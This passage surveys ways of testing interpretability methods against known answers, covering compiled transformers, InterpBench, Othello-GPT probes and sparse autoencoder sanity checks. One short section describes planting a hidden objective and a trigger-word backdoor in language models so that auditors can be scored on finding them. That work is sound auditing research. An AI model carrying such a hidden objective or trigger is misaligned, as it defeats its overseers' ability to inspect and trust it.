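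In a vision transformer trained on the balanced images, the figure was about 70 percent. The other 30 percent could be an error of the attribution methods or a real effect of the background on this network, and we can't tell which from knowing what each picture contains. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) measures a part's influence on the model directly, by removing the part from a synthetic input, such as the wings from a drawn bird, and recording the change in the output. This shows how much the wings matter to the network, but not what the network computes to produce its output.

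Lee and colleagues argue that known answers are trustworthy only when the network is handcrafted, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well. They wrote the weights of small networks by hand and compared them with networks trained on the same tasks. In one task, a second feature can cancel the effect of the first. As an invented example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 10c). When x = 0.8 and c = 1, the output is zero and small changes to either input leave it at zero, so a gradient-based method gives both features zero importance, even though setting c to 0 would raise the output to 0.8.

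On the handcrafted networks for this task, integrated gradients, a gradient method, had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which tries combinations of inputs. On the trained networks, the errors were 0.060 and 0.068, respectively. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained networks spread the cancellation over several units, so fewer gradients vanish. Handcrafting a network provides a known answer, but a method's accuracy can depend on how someone chose to write the network.

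### Compiling a program into weights

Writing weights by hand is impractical for longer computations. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the process with a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in its input. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) calculate at each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back.

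Their main example computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program first marks each position with 1 if it holds an x and 0 otherwise, a variable called is_x. It then selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and averages is_x over the selection. For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

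1. Trace the program and draw a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. Translate each node on its own. A calculation at a single position becomes an MLP, and selecting and averaging becomes an attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
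5. Give every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and connect the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. Because each number's role is known, a concept-detection method can be marked right or wrong. After the first MLP, a probe for "this letter is x" could use either the is_x coordinate or the input coordinate for the letter x, since both carry the same information. Of the two, only is_x would change the answer if it were altered from then on.

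Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and give each variable its own axis, so a method that only read off single coordinates would do very well on them. To make compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, without changing the other weights. The network for counting x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, the trained matrix kept is_x and the answer and dropped the irrelevant letters, whereas principal component analysis, which selects directions by variance, did not.

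Squeezing can also change the computation. A compiled program for sorting numbers stores each number's target position as a set of on/off values, one per position. The squeezed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to have replaced the on/off values with a single number, even though its training penalised departures from the original's outputs. Lindner and colleagues concede that the program is no longer an exact ground truth after squeezing. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

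### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to train an ordinary network so that chosen parts of it carry chosen variables of a program. This uses patching, which replaces one part's activations during a run on a base input with its activations from a run on a source input. If that part carries the variable, the network's output should match the program's output after the same variable is swapped. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match, and one can train the network to increase it.

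Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, show that this is not enough. Suppose the program is 3x + 2, and we want a part A of the network to carry 3x. Training might produce a network with three parts (the numbers here are invented):

A = 3x, B = x, C = −x, output = A + B + C + 2.

Without patching, the network's output is always right. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, patching A gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the program's output when 3x is swapped. Patching B should change nothing, but it gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the parts that should be idle and penalise any change in the output. Their full training loss combines this penalty with terms for correct answers and correct swaps.

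InterpBench contains 86 transformers made this way. 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until every swap on held-out data gave the right result and no patch to a part outside the intended circuit changed the output. Without the strictness term, patches to those parts often had large effects.

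In a check with a different intervention, replacing idle parts with their average activation did no harm, but setting them to zero did. The strictness term permits this because swapping has no effect on a part that always contributes the same constant. Gupta and colleagues say that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but they also note that setting activations to zero is widely considered unreliable. The second explanation seems more likely, since a part that only adds a constant doesn't encode any variable of the program.

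These networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more than compiled ones do. Their weights have a similar distribution, and ACDC, an automatic method that finds circuits by intervening on connections, behaves on them more as it does on ordinarily trained networks. On the 16 main networks, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients, although earlier tests had found little difference between the two methods.

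Gupta and colleagues go too far in describing their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method which fails on it will not give faithful results on large models. They found that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and this could explain why some gradient methods did badly. The benchmark is also limited as a test of concept detection, because the training fixes which attention head or MLP carries a variable but not the direction that encodes it, and each network performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features to test them.

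### Specified variables in ordinary language models

Researchers can run the same swaps on language models that were not built to follow a program. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this with four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were to complete sentences with the right name, do two-digit arithmetic, and answer two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the simpler kind, the prompt states that a box is brown, and the model has to pick the box's colour from four options.

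In a multiple-choice task, one variable might be the position of the correct option. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with the options in different orders, patches part of the activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as it would if only that position had changed. Researchers compare methods for choosing which part to patch by how well this works. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to patch from labelled swaps, did best. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than single neurons.

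DAS has an advantage because its training optimises the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Comparing sparse autoencoders with single neurons is more informative, since single neurons don't have that advantage. The result is evidence that the autoencoders' latents were not a better way to isolate these particular variables, though they might be for others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear functions in a later competition on the same benchmark. But a more flexible method has more ways to pass the test, much as a flexible probe can fit random labels. Nobody knows the true variables in Llama, so a good score cannot show that a method found the only set that works.

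### Listing every explanation of a small network

How many explanations pass such tests can be counted if the network is small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so for networks that compute simple functions of on/off inputs. Their main example computes XOR, which is on if exactly one of two inputs is on. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They asked whether the usual criteria make the explanation identifiable, that is, leave only one, and used three definitions:

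- A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections with a path from input to output. It is perfect if it gives the right answers with everything else deleted.
- An interpretation assigns the values 0 and 1 to ranges of each neuron's activation, so that every neuron in the circuit acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it.
- A candidate algorithm is causally aligned with the network if all swaps of its variables have the same effect in both, which means an IIA of 1.

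The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms, testing only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways to map their variables onto its neurons.

A second network of the same size shows where the interpretations come from. One of its circuits has 24, which Méloux and colleagues list in full. Both neurons in its first hidden layer are most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. What each neuron seems to detect depends on where one draws the line between 0 and 1:

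| Interpretations | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 24 | "not both" (above −0.003) | "neither" (above 0.693) |
| 12 of 24 | "neither" (above 0.321) | "not both" (above 0.230) |

XOR is on when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so either reading works. The two readings contradict each other about which neuron detects what, partly because both require every neuron to be either on or off. A description with three levels per neuron would cover both readings.

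The number 24 also overstates the disagreement, because the list contains only six different sets of boundaries, each with four combinations of gate labels. Those four differ only for combinations of values that never occur. For example, "neither" can't be true while "not both" is false, so a later neuron that is on whenever "not both" is true fits a gate that copies "not both" as well as it fits one that is on if either value is true. This is the same problem as the missing red circle, but inside the network. Patching the first neuron from a run with both inputs on, and the second from a run with both off, creates the missing combination, which could help distinguish the gates. The totals for the main network probably include many near-duplicates of this kind too.

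### Why swaps leave several answers

Causal alignment already involves interventions, yet it did not single out one algorithm. One reason is that it tests only the parts to which an explanation assigns a variable. In the invented network for 3x + 2, one explanation is that A carries 3x and the network then adds 2. Another is that B carries x and the network then adds 2x + 2. Patching B from a source input s into a base input b gives

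3b + s − b + 2 = s + 2b + 2,

exactly as the second explanation predicts. Both explanations pass every possible swap, because each treats whatever happens elsewhere as given. More swaps of the same kind would not separate them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. Large language models are much larger but also perform many tasks, so it is hard to say whether they would have more or fewer explanations per task.

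One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept several explanations as long as they predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. They cite a dispute over DAS, in which critics objected that patching can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of DAS answered, among other things, that the explanations still predict the output and can be used to control it. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but it does not help to determine whether the first neuron detects "neither" or "not both".

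Stricter criteria are another option. In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to reject a quite different algorithm. A more promising requirement is that an explanation account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. This would reject the first explanation of the 3x + 2 network, since B and C affect the output, and is similar to what InterpBench's strictness term enforces. Méloux and colleagues also suggest validating an explanation by many different criteria, as neuroscientists do. They leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations with different underlying entities but identical predictions.

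### Seven analytic choices

Méloux and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and counted the explanations that met them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the criteria to test whether two competent analysts of the same model would report the same explanation. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name, and varied seven choices: the objective used to find the circuit, the way of deleting components, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

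Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, that identifies the part of the model that matters most and how spread out the circuit is. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5 percent). The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

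Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. An analyst who keeps only the ten strongest connections and one who keeps thousands may disagree without either being wrong. With the metric fixed, the rate of disagreement was still 59.4 percent. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the rate was 27.1 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits, so the circuits do carry information about the model. The 27.1 percent figure is low partly because all circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. At each smaller size, with the original statements, analysts would disagree 34 to 58 percent of the time.

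These figures cover one model and one task, and they measure something different from the XOR counts. Deleting a component and patching it test different things, so their results need not conflict unless someone reports them all as "the circuit" for the task. Researchers who triangulate should therefore decide which claim they are testing before they compare methods, and report how the result changes with the settings.

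### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Experimenters can also train a language model to have a known objective or behaviour. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective so that an auditor's guess could be checked. Lee and colleagues planted a simpler behaviour by fine-tuning a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In a version that responded very reliably, but whose other abilities had degraded somewhat, removing words one at a time identified the trigger with a perfect score of 1.00. In a version that responded less reliably, the same method scored 0.08, which could mean that the method failed or that the trigger had less influence on that model. Planting a behaviour or objective lets experimenters check whether an auditor named it correctly,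 but they can't check whether the auditor found the right direction in the model's activations, because they don't know which activations carry it.

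## Finding the board in a network trained on Othello moves

Experimenters can work out the true position in a board game after every move, even if the network they train on those moves was not built to store it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used this to test whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves comes to represent the board.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

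Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols and was given neither the board nor the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games. A network trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.2 percent of the time.

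### A board that linear probes could not find

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the random network. If the probe had computed the board from the moves itself, it should have done well on the random network too.

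"Emergent World Representations" tested whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves. It changed the network's activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different state for one square. It then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrong and missing moves. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Across another 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, even though these positions could not arise in legal play and the network could not have memorised the right moves from past games.

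The interventions are strong evidence that the network uses information about the board. Li and colleagues also concluded from the probes that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", but this conclusion turned out to depend on the labels.

### Black or mine?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs in the same network. Instead of black or white, they called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best results across layers were:

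| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if white is to move and 0 if black is. The disc is black in two of the four cases:

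| t (white to move) | m (disc is "mine") | Disc is black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Black" is therefore the exclusive-or (XOR) of m and t. Suppose the activations store m and t as separate directions. A linear probe for "black" needs weights p and q and a constant b such that

p + b > 0 and q + b > 0, but b ≤ 0 and p + q + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives p + q + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives p + q + 2b ≤ 0, so no such weights exist. The 75 percent accuracy fits this account well. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75 percent of the time.

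A nonlinear probe can compute the answer with two hidden units:

black = ReLU(m − t) + ReLU(t − m).

The random-network control showed that the probe could not work out the whole board from the moves, but it could not rule out that the probe did some of the work. Othello-GPT did the hard part, tracking which discs had been flipped, and the probe did the last step.

Conversely, if the network had stored colour and turn, "mine" would have been the XOR of the two, and a linear probe for "mine" would have failed. A nonlinear probe would predict both colour and "mine" well in either case, so only the linear probe distinguishes the two cases.

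Interventions alone would not have shown whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". The player to move is fixed in any given position, so an edit that turns a black disc white also switches it between "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues edited the board representation by adding the linear probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the 0.12 for edits with the nonlinear probe. The linear edit does somewhat favour "mine" and "yours" as the labels, because it uses the same vector whoever is to move, while a vector for "black" would have to push in opposite directions on alternate turns.

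Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which supports the new labels. Together with the probes and edits, this makes a convincing case that Othello-GPT stores each disc as the current player's or the opponent's and uses the information in that form.

The conclusion still depends on preferring linear descriptions. This preference is well founded because each layer of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. But Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. The choice of concepts to test is therefore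 a source of ambiguity, even when the researcher knows the true value of each one.

### What sparse autoencoders recovered

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so they might have found "mine" and "yours" without anyone having to think of those concepts first. But early results were poor. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report*, found latents for only 9 of 180 board-state features.

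Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar network for chess. They scored each one in two ways:

- Coverage asks whether single latents match single facts about the board, such as "there is a black disc on C4". For each fact, it takes the best F1 score of any latent, then averages over the facts. If a latent is right in a share P of the cases where it is on, and on in a share R of the cases where the fact is true, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
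- Reconstruction asks whether the latents together determine the board. It keeps the latents that are right at least 95 percent of the time about some fact, predicts that fact whenever one of them is on, and computes F1 for the resulting board.

The best results for Othello were:

| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
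| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two scores can differ this much if latents respond to a disc only in certain configurations. A latent that is right whenever it activates but catches only 40 percent of the cases has an F1 of 0.57. Several such latents that catch different cases could still recover the square almost perfectly. The latents therefore carry most of the information about the board, but individual latents often don't correspond to single squares. In chess, coverage was 0.48 and reconstruction 0.85.

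Low coverage does not necessarily mean the autoencoder failed, because researchers wrote the list of facts and may have left out some that the network represents. For Othello, the list contained only the colour of the disc on each square. Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped, and that editing this information changed the network's predictions. A latent for "just flipped" would correspond to something real in the network but add little to the coverage score. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are preferable to linear probes for Othello-GPT because they separate compositional features better, while probes mainly find what is useful for classification.

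Karvonen and colleagues avoided the label problem by using only activations from just before white's move. With the turn fixed, "black" always means "yours", so the XOR disappears. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they can't show which of the two labels a latent follows when the turn changes.

### Many local rules

Even if the board can be read and edited, the network may also use something else to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became correct with the layer at which the list of legal moves did. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This remained true when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. Editing the board in these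 positions still worked, however, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and something simpler.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the rules the network uses to track the board. One rule in the early layers is, in effect, that if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule produces errors when B4 or C4 is already "mine", and later layers correct these errors.

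In the later layers, Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a set of patterns that make one particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75 percent of them almost perfectly. They think Othello-GPT probably works by adding up many independent rules, although they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted the neuron's activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70 percent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

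They then switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a move legal. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the results were:

| Effect on the legal move | Chosen pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
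| Share of cases falling below 1% of the original | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The control makes this better evidence for the rules than a match between neurons and patterns alone. But even with the chosen pattern, the move rarely lost nearly all its probability, and half the average effect also appeared with the control. Other neurons must contribute to the same prediction, and some of the switched-off neurons must do more than their trees describe.

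Local rules are also more compatible with a coherent algorithm than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves checks one square after another. If a network runs all these checks at once, they look like a mass of unrelated rules, even if a short program could generate them. Othello-GPT has to work out much of the position in parallel because it has only eight layers, and updating the board one move at a time could take up to 60 steps.

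The rules of the game also favour local checks, because the legality of a move depends only on the square itself and the lines through it, which contain at most 25 other squares. A neuron that checks one of those lines is therefore doing just what the rules require. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which describes the network as learning a hidden model of the game, is wrong to say that legality depends on the configuration of the whole board.

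### One board model or several?

Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. If a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game, the probes and edits are enough to show that Othello-GPT has one. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the evidence to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all of which learned to play and developed very similar board features. But this similarity does not show whether each network has one unified model of the game or a collection of rules that together determine the board state.

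Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for unity in the probes. A standard linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. They replaced these with a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state and a matrix B computed from the activations, so that the score for state c on square s is

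score = rₛᵀ B f_c.

This probe was 99 percent accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for a standard probe. That reduction overstates how much structure the squares share. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so a standard probe needs just two directions per square, or 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the real reduction is about 14 percent. Edits with both probes worked almost perfectly, so they aren't evidence for one description over the other. The learned square vectors did reflect the rows and columns of the board, which is more suggestive of shared structure. Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their probes and thought it might come from correlations between neighbouring squares.

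In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with different rules to see what happens when one network has to learn two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as probes trained on that other game, so the network seems to represent both boards in the same way.

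A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 handles the conflicts between these two games. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit on openings that were legal in both games, and measured how the network divided its probability between moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received a share of 0.48 without steering, and 0.68 or 0.01 with steering, depending on its direction. Steering a neighbouring attention head made no difference. This is good evidence that the network represents the board in the same way for both games and uses a separate mechanism to choose the rules.

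The result was different for a variant that deletes trapped discs. Long openings legal in both games are extremely rare in that variant's training data. On such openings, probes in layer 5 were about 99 percent accurate for the ordinary board but only 67 percent accurate for the variant's. The network had largely stopped tracking the variant's board, although steering in the early layers partly restored it. So the number of boards a single network tracks can depend on the input.

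A stricter definition of a world model requires the network to treat two lists of moves alike whenever they lead to the same position. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that, in a study by Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on championship games failed this test, while one trained on random games did not. The championship network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

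Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves, and probes can read the board from it almost perfectly, even though it probably relies on memorised sequences. They may be right, but Li and colleagues' championship network is not a clear example, because even their best nonlinear probe misread 9.4 percent of the board's squares.

Cao and colleagues found that the network trained on random games gives more total probability to illegal moves as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. Its error rate is still very low because that measure counts only the top prediction. The rise comes late in the game. Nanda and colleagues had found that, at this stage, the board is harder to read from the network and correct moves often appear before the board does. Shortcuts that usually work could explain all three findings, but nobody has yet traced the illegal moves to particular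 shortcuts.

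## Sparse autoencoders tested on activations with known features

In the Othello experiments, a low coverage score could mean that the autoencoder had failed or that the researchers' list of facts left out something the network stores. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by training the autoencoder on artificial activations instead of a network's. The experimenter chooses a set of directions and makes each activation vector by adding up a few of them at random, so the list of true features is complete. This method tests only the autoencoder, and its relevance to language models depends on how closely their activations resemble the artificial ones.

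### The equations

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of n activations and has m latents, usually many more than n. It computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It computes a weighted sum for each latent, and the function σ, such as ReLU, sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activity z. Training minimises

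L = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ),

where ‖z‖₁ is the total activity of the latents and λ sets the price of activity.

The true features do not appear in this loss, and it can favour the wrong ones. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occur together with strengths 3 and 4, giving x = (3, 4). Two latents along the true directions reconstruct x perfectly with a penalty of 7λ. A single latent along the mixture (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs x perfectly, but its activity is 5, so the penalty is 5λ. If the two features occur together often enough, training will favour the mixture.

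Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders must reconstruct the input from a small first group of latents, then from progressively larger groups that each contain the previous one. This pushes general features into the first group.

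### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

Here bᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength, usually fairly close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version every feature had the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because the latents of real autoencoders also vary widely in how often they activate.

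The autoencoders had the right settings for the task, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Korznikov and colleagues scored reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variance in x that x̂ reproduces, and recovery of a feature by the highest cosine similarity between its direction and that of any latent. The share of features recovered was:

| Design | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
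|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others, but explained variance did not distinguish the four designs because it was about 71 percent for all of them.

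### How reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor

When features occur with unequal frequencies, the score depends mostly on the frequent ones. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. The remaining 57 percent add so little to the total variance that recovering them would hardly change the score. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features, showing the same bias towards high-variance features that caused several methods to miss parity in the small networks.

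With equal frequencies, no feature matters more than another, so there must be another reason. Directions unrelated to the true ones can do much of the work because there are so many of them. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the part of the vector along that direction removes 0.34², or about 12 percent, of its squared length. If one could choose 20 directions in turn, each removing 12 percent of what was left, the remainder would be

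0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08.

This rough and slightly optimistic estimate suggests that a set of random directions could reconstruct most of any vector. An ordinary encoder would do worse with the same directions because it selects all its latents at once.

### Was the test too hard?

A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, is that identifying which k of m known directions are active in a vector takes on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. Here that is 20 × ln(3200/20) ≈ 101, and the vectors had 100. The rule is rough because it omits a constant that depends on the method, but it suggests that identifying the active features would have been difficult even with every direction known in advance.

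However, difficulty alone can't explain the failures. The rule applies to decoding a single vector, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions from many vectors and can average out some of the confusion. TopK recovered nearly all the directions from the same kind of data with the same number of latents, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

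### Freezing parts of an autoencoder at random

For autoencoders trained on language models, researchers have to rely on proxy metrics. Besides explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues used three:

- Interpretability. A language model describes a latent after seeing the texts that activate it most. Another then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
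- Sparse probing. For a labelled concept such as sentiment, one finds the latent whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a probe on that latent alone.
- Causal editing. For a sentence about Paris, one swaps in some latent values from Tokyo to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that it still says people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

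Autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, were compared with three versions in which some parameters were kept at or near their random starting values. The Frozen Decoder kept its initial random directions. The Frozen Encoder kept its initial random encoder weights and learned only thresholds and directions. The Soft-Frozen Decoder could move each direction, but the direction's cosine similarity with its starting point had to stay at least 0.8.

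The best baseline scores were close to those of full training: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the last two come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
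| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The metrics therefore detect only a small benefit of training, and a high score alone is weak evidence that the latents match the model's features.

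Agreement between the metrics doesn't help much either. Suppose good autoencoders pass each test 90 percent of the time and bad ones pass 85 percent of the time (these figures are invented). Passing four such tests would raise the probability that an autoencoder is good from 0.50 to only 0.56, even if the tests' errors were independent.

### What the frozen versions could still learn

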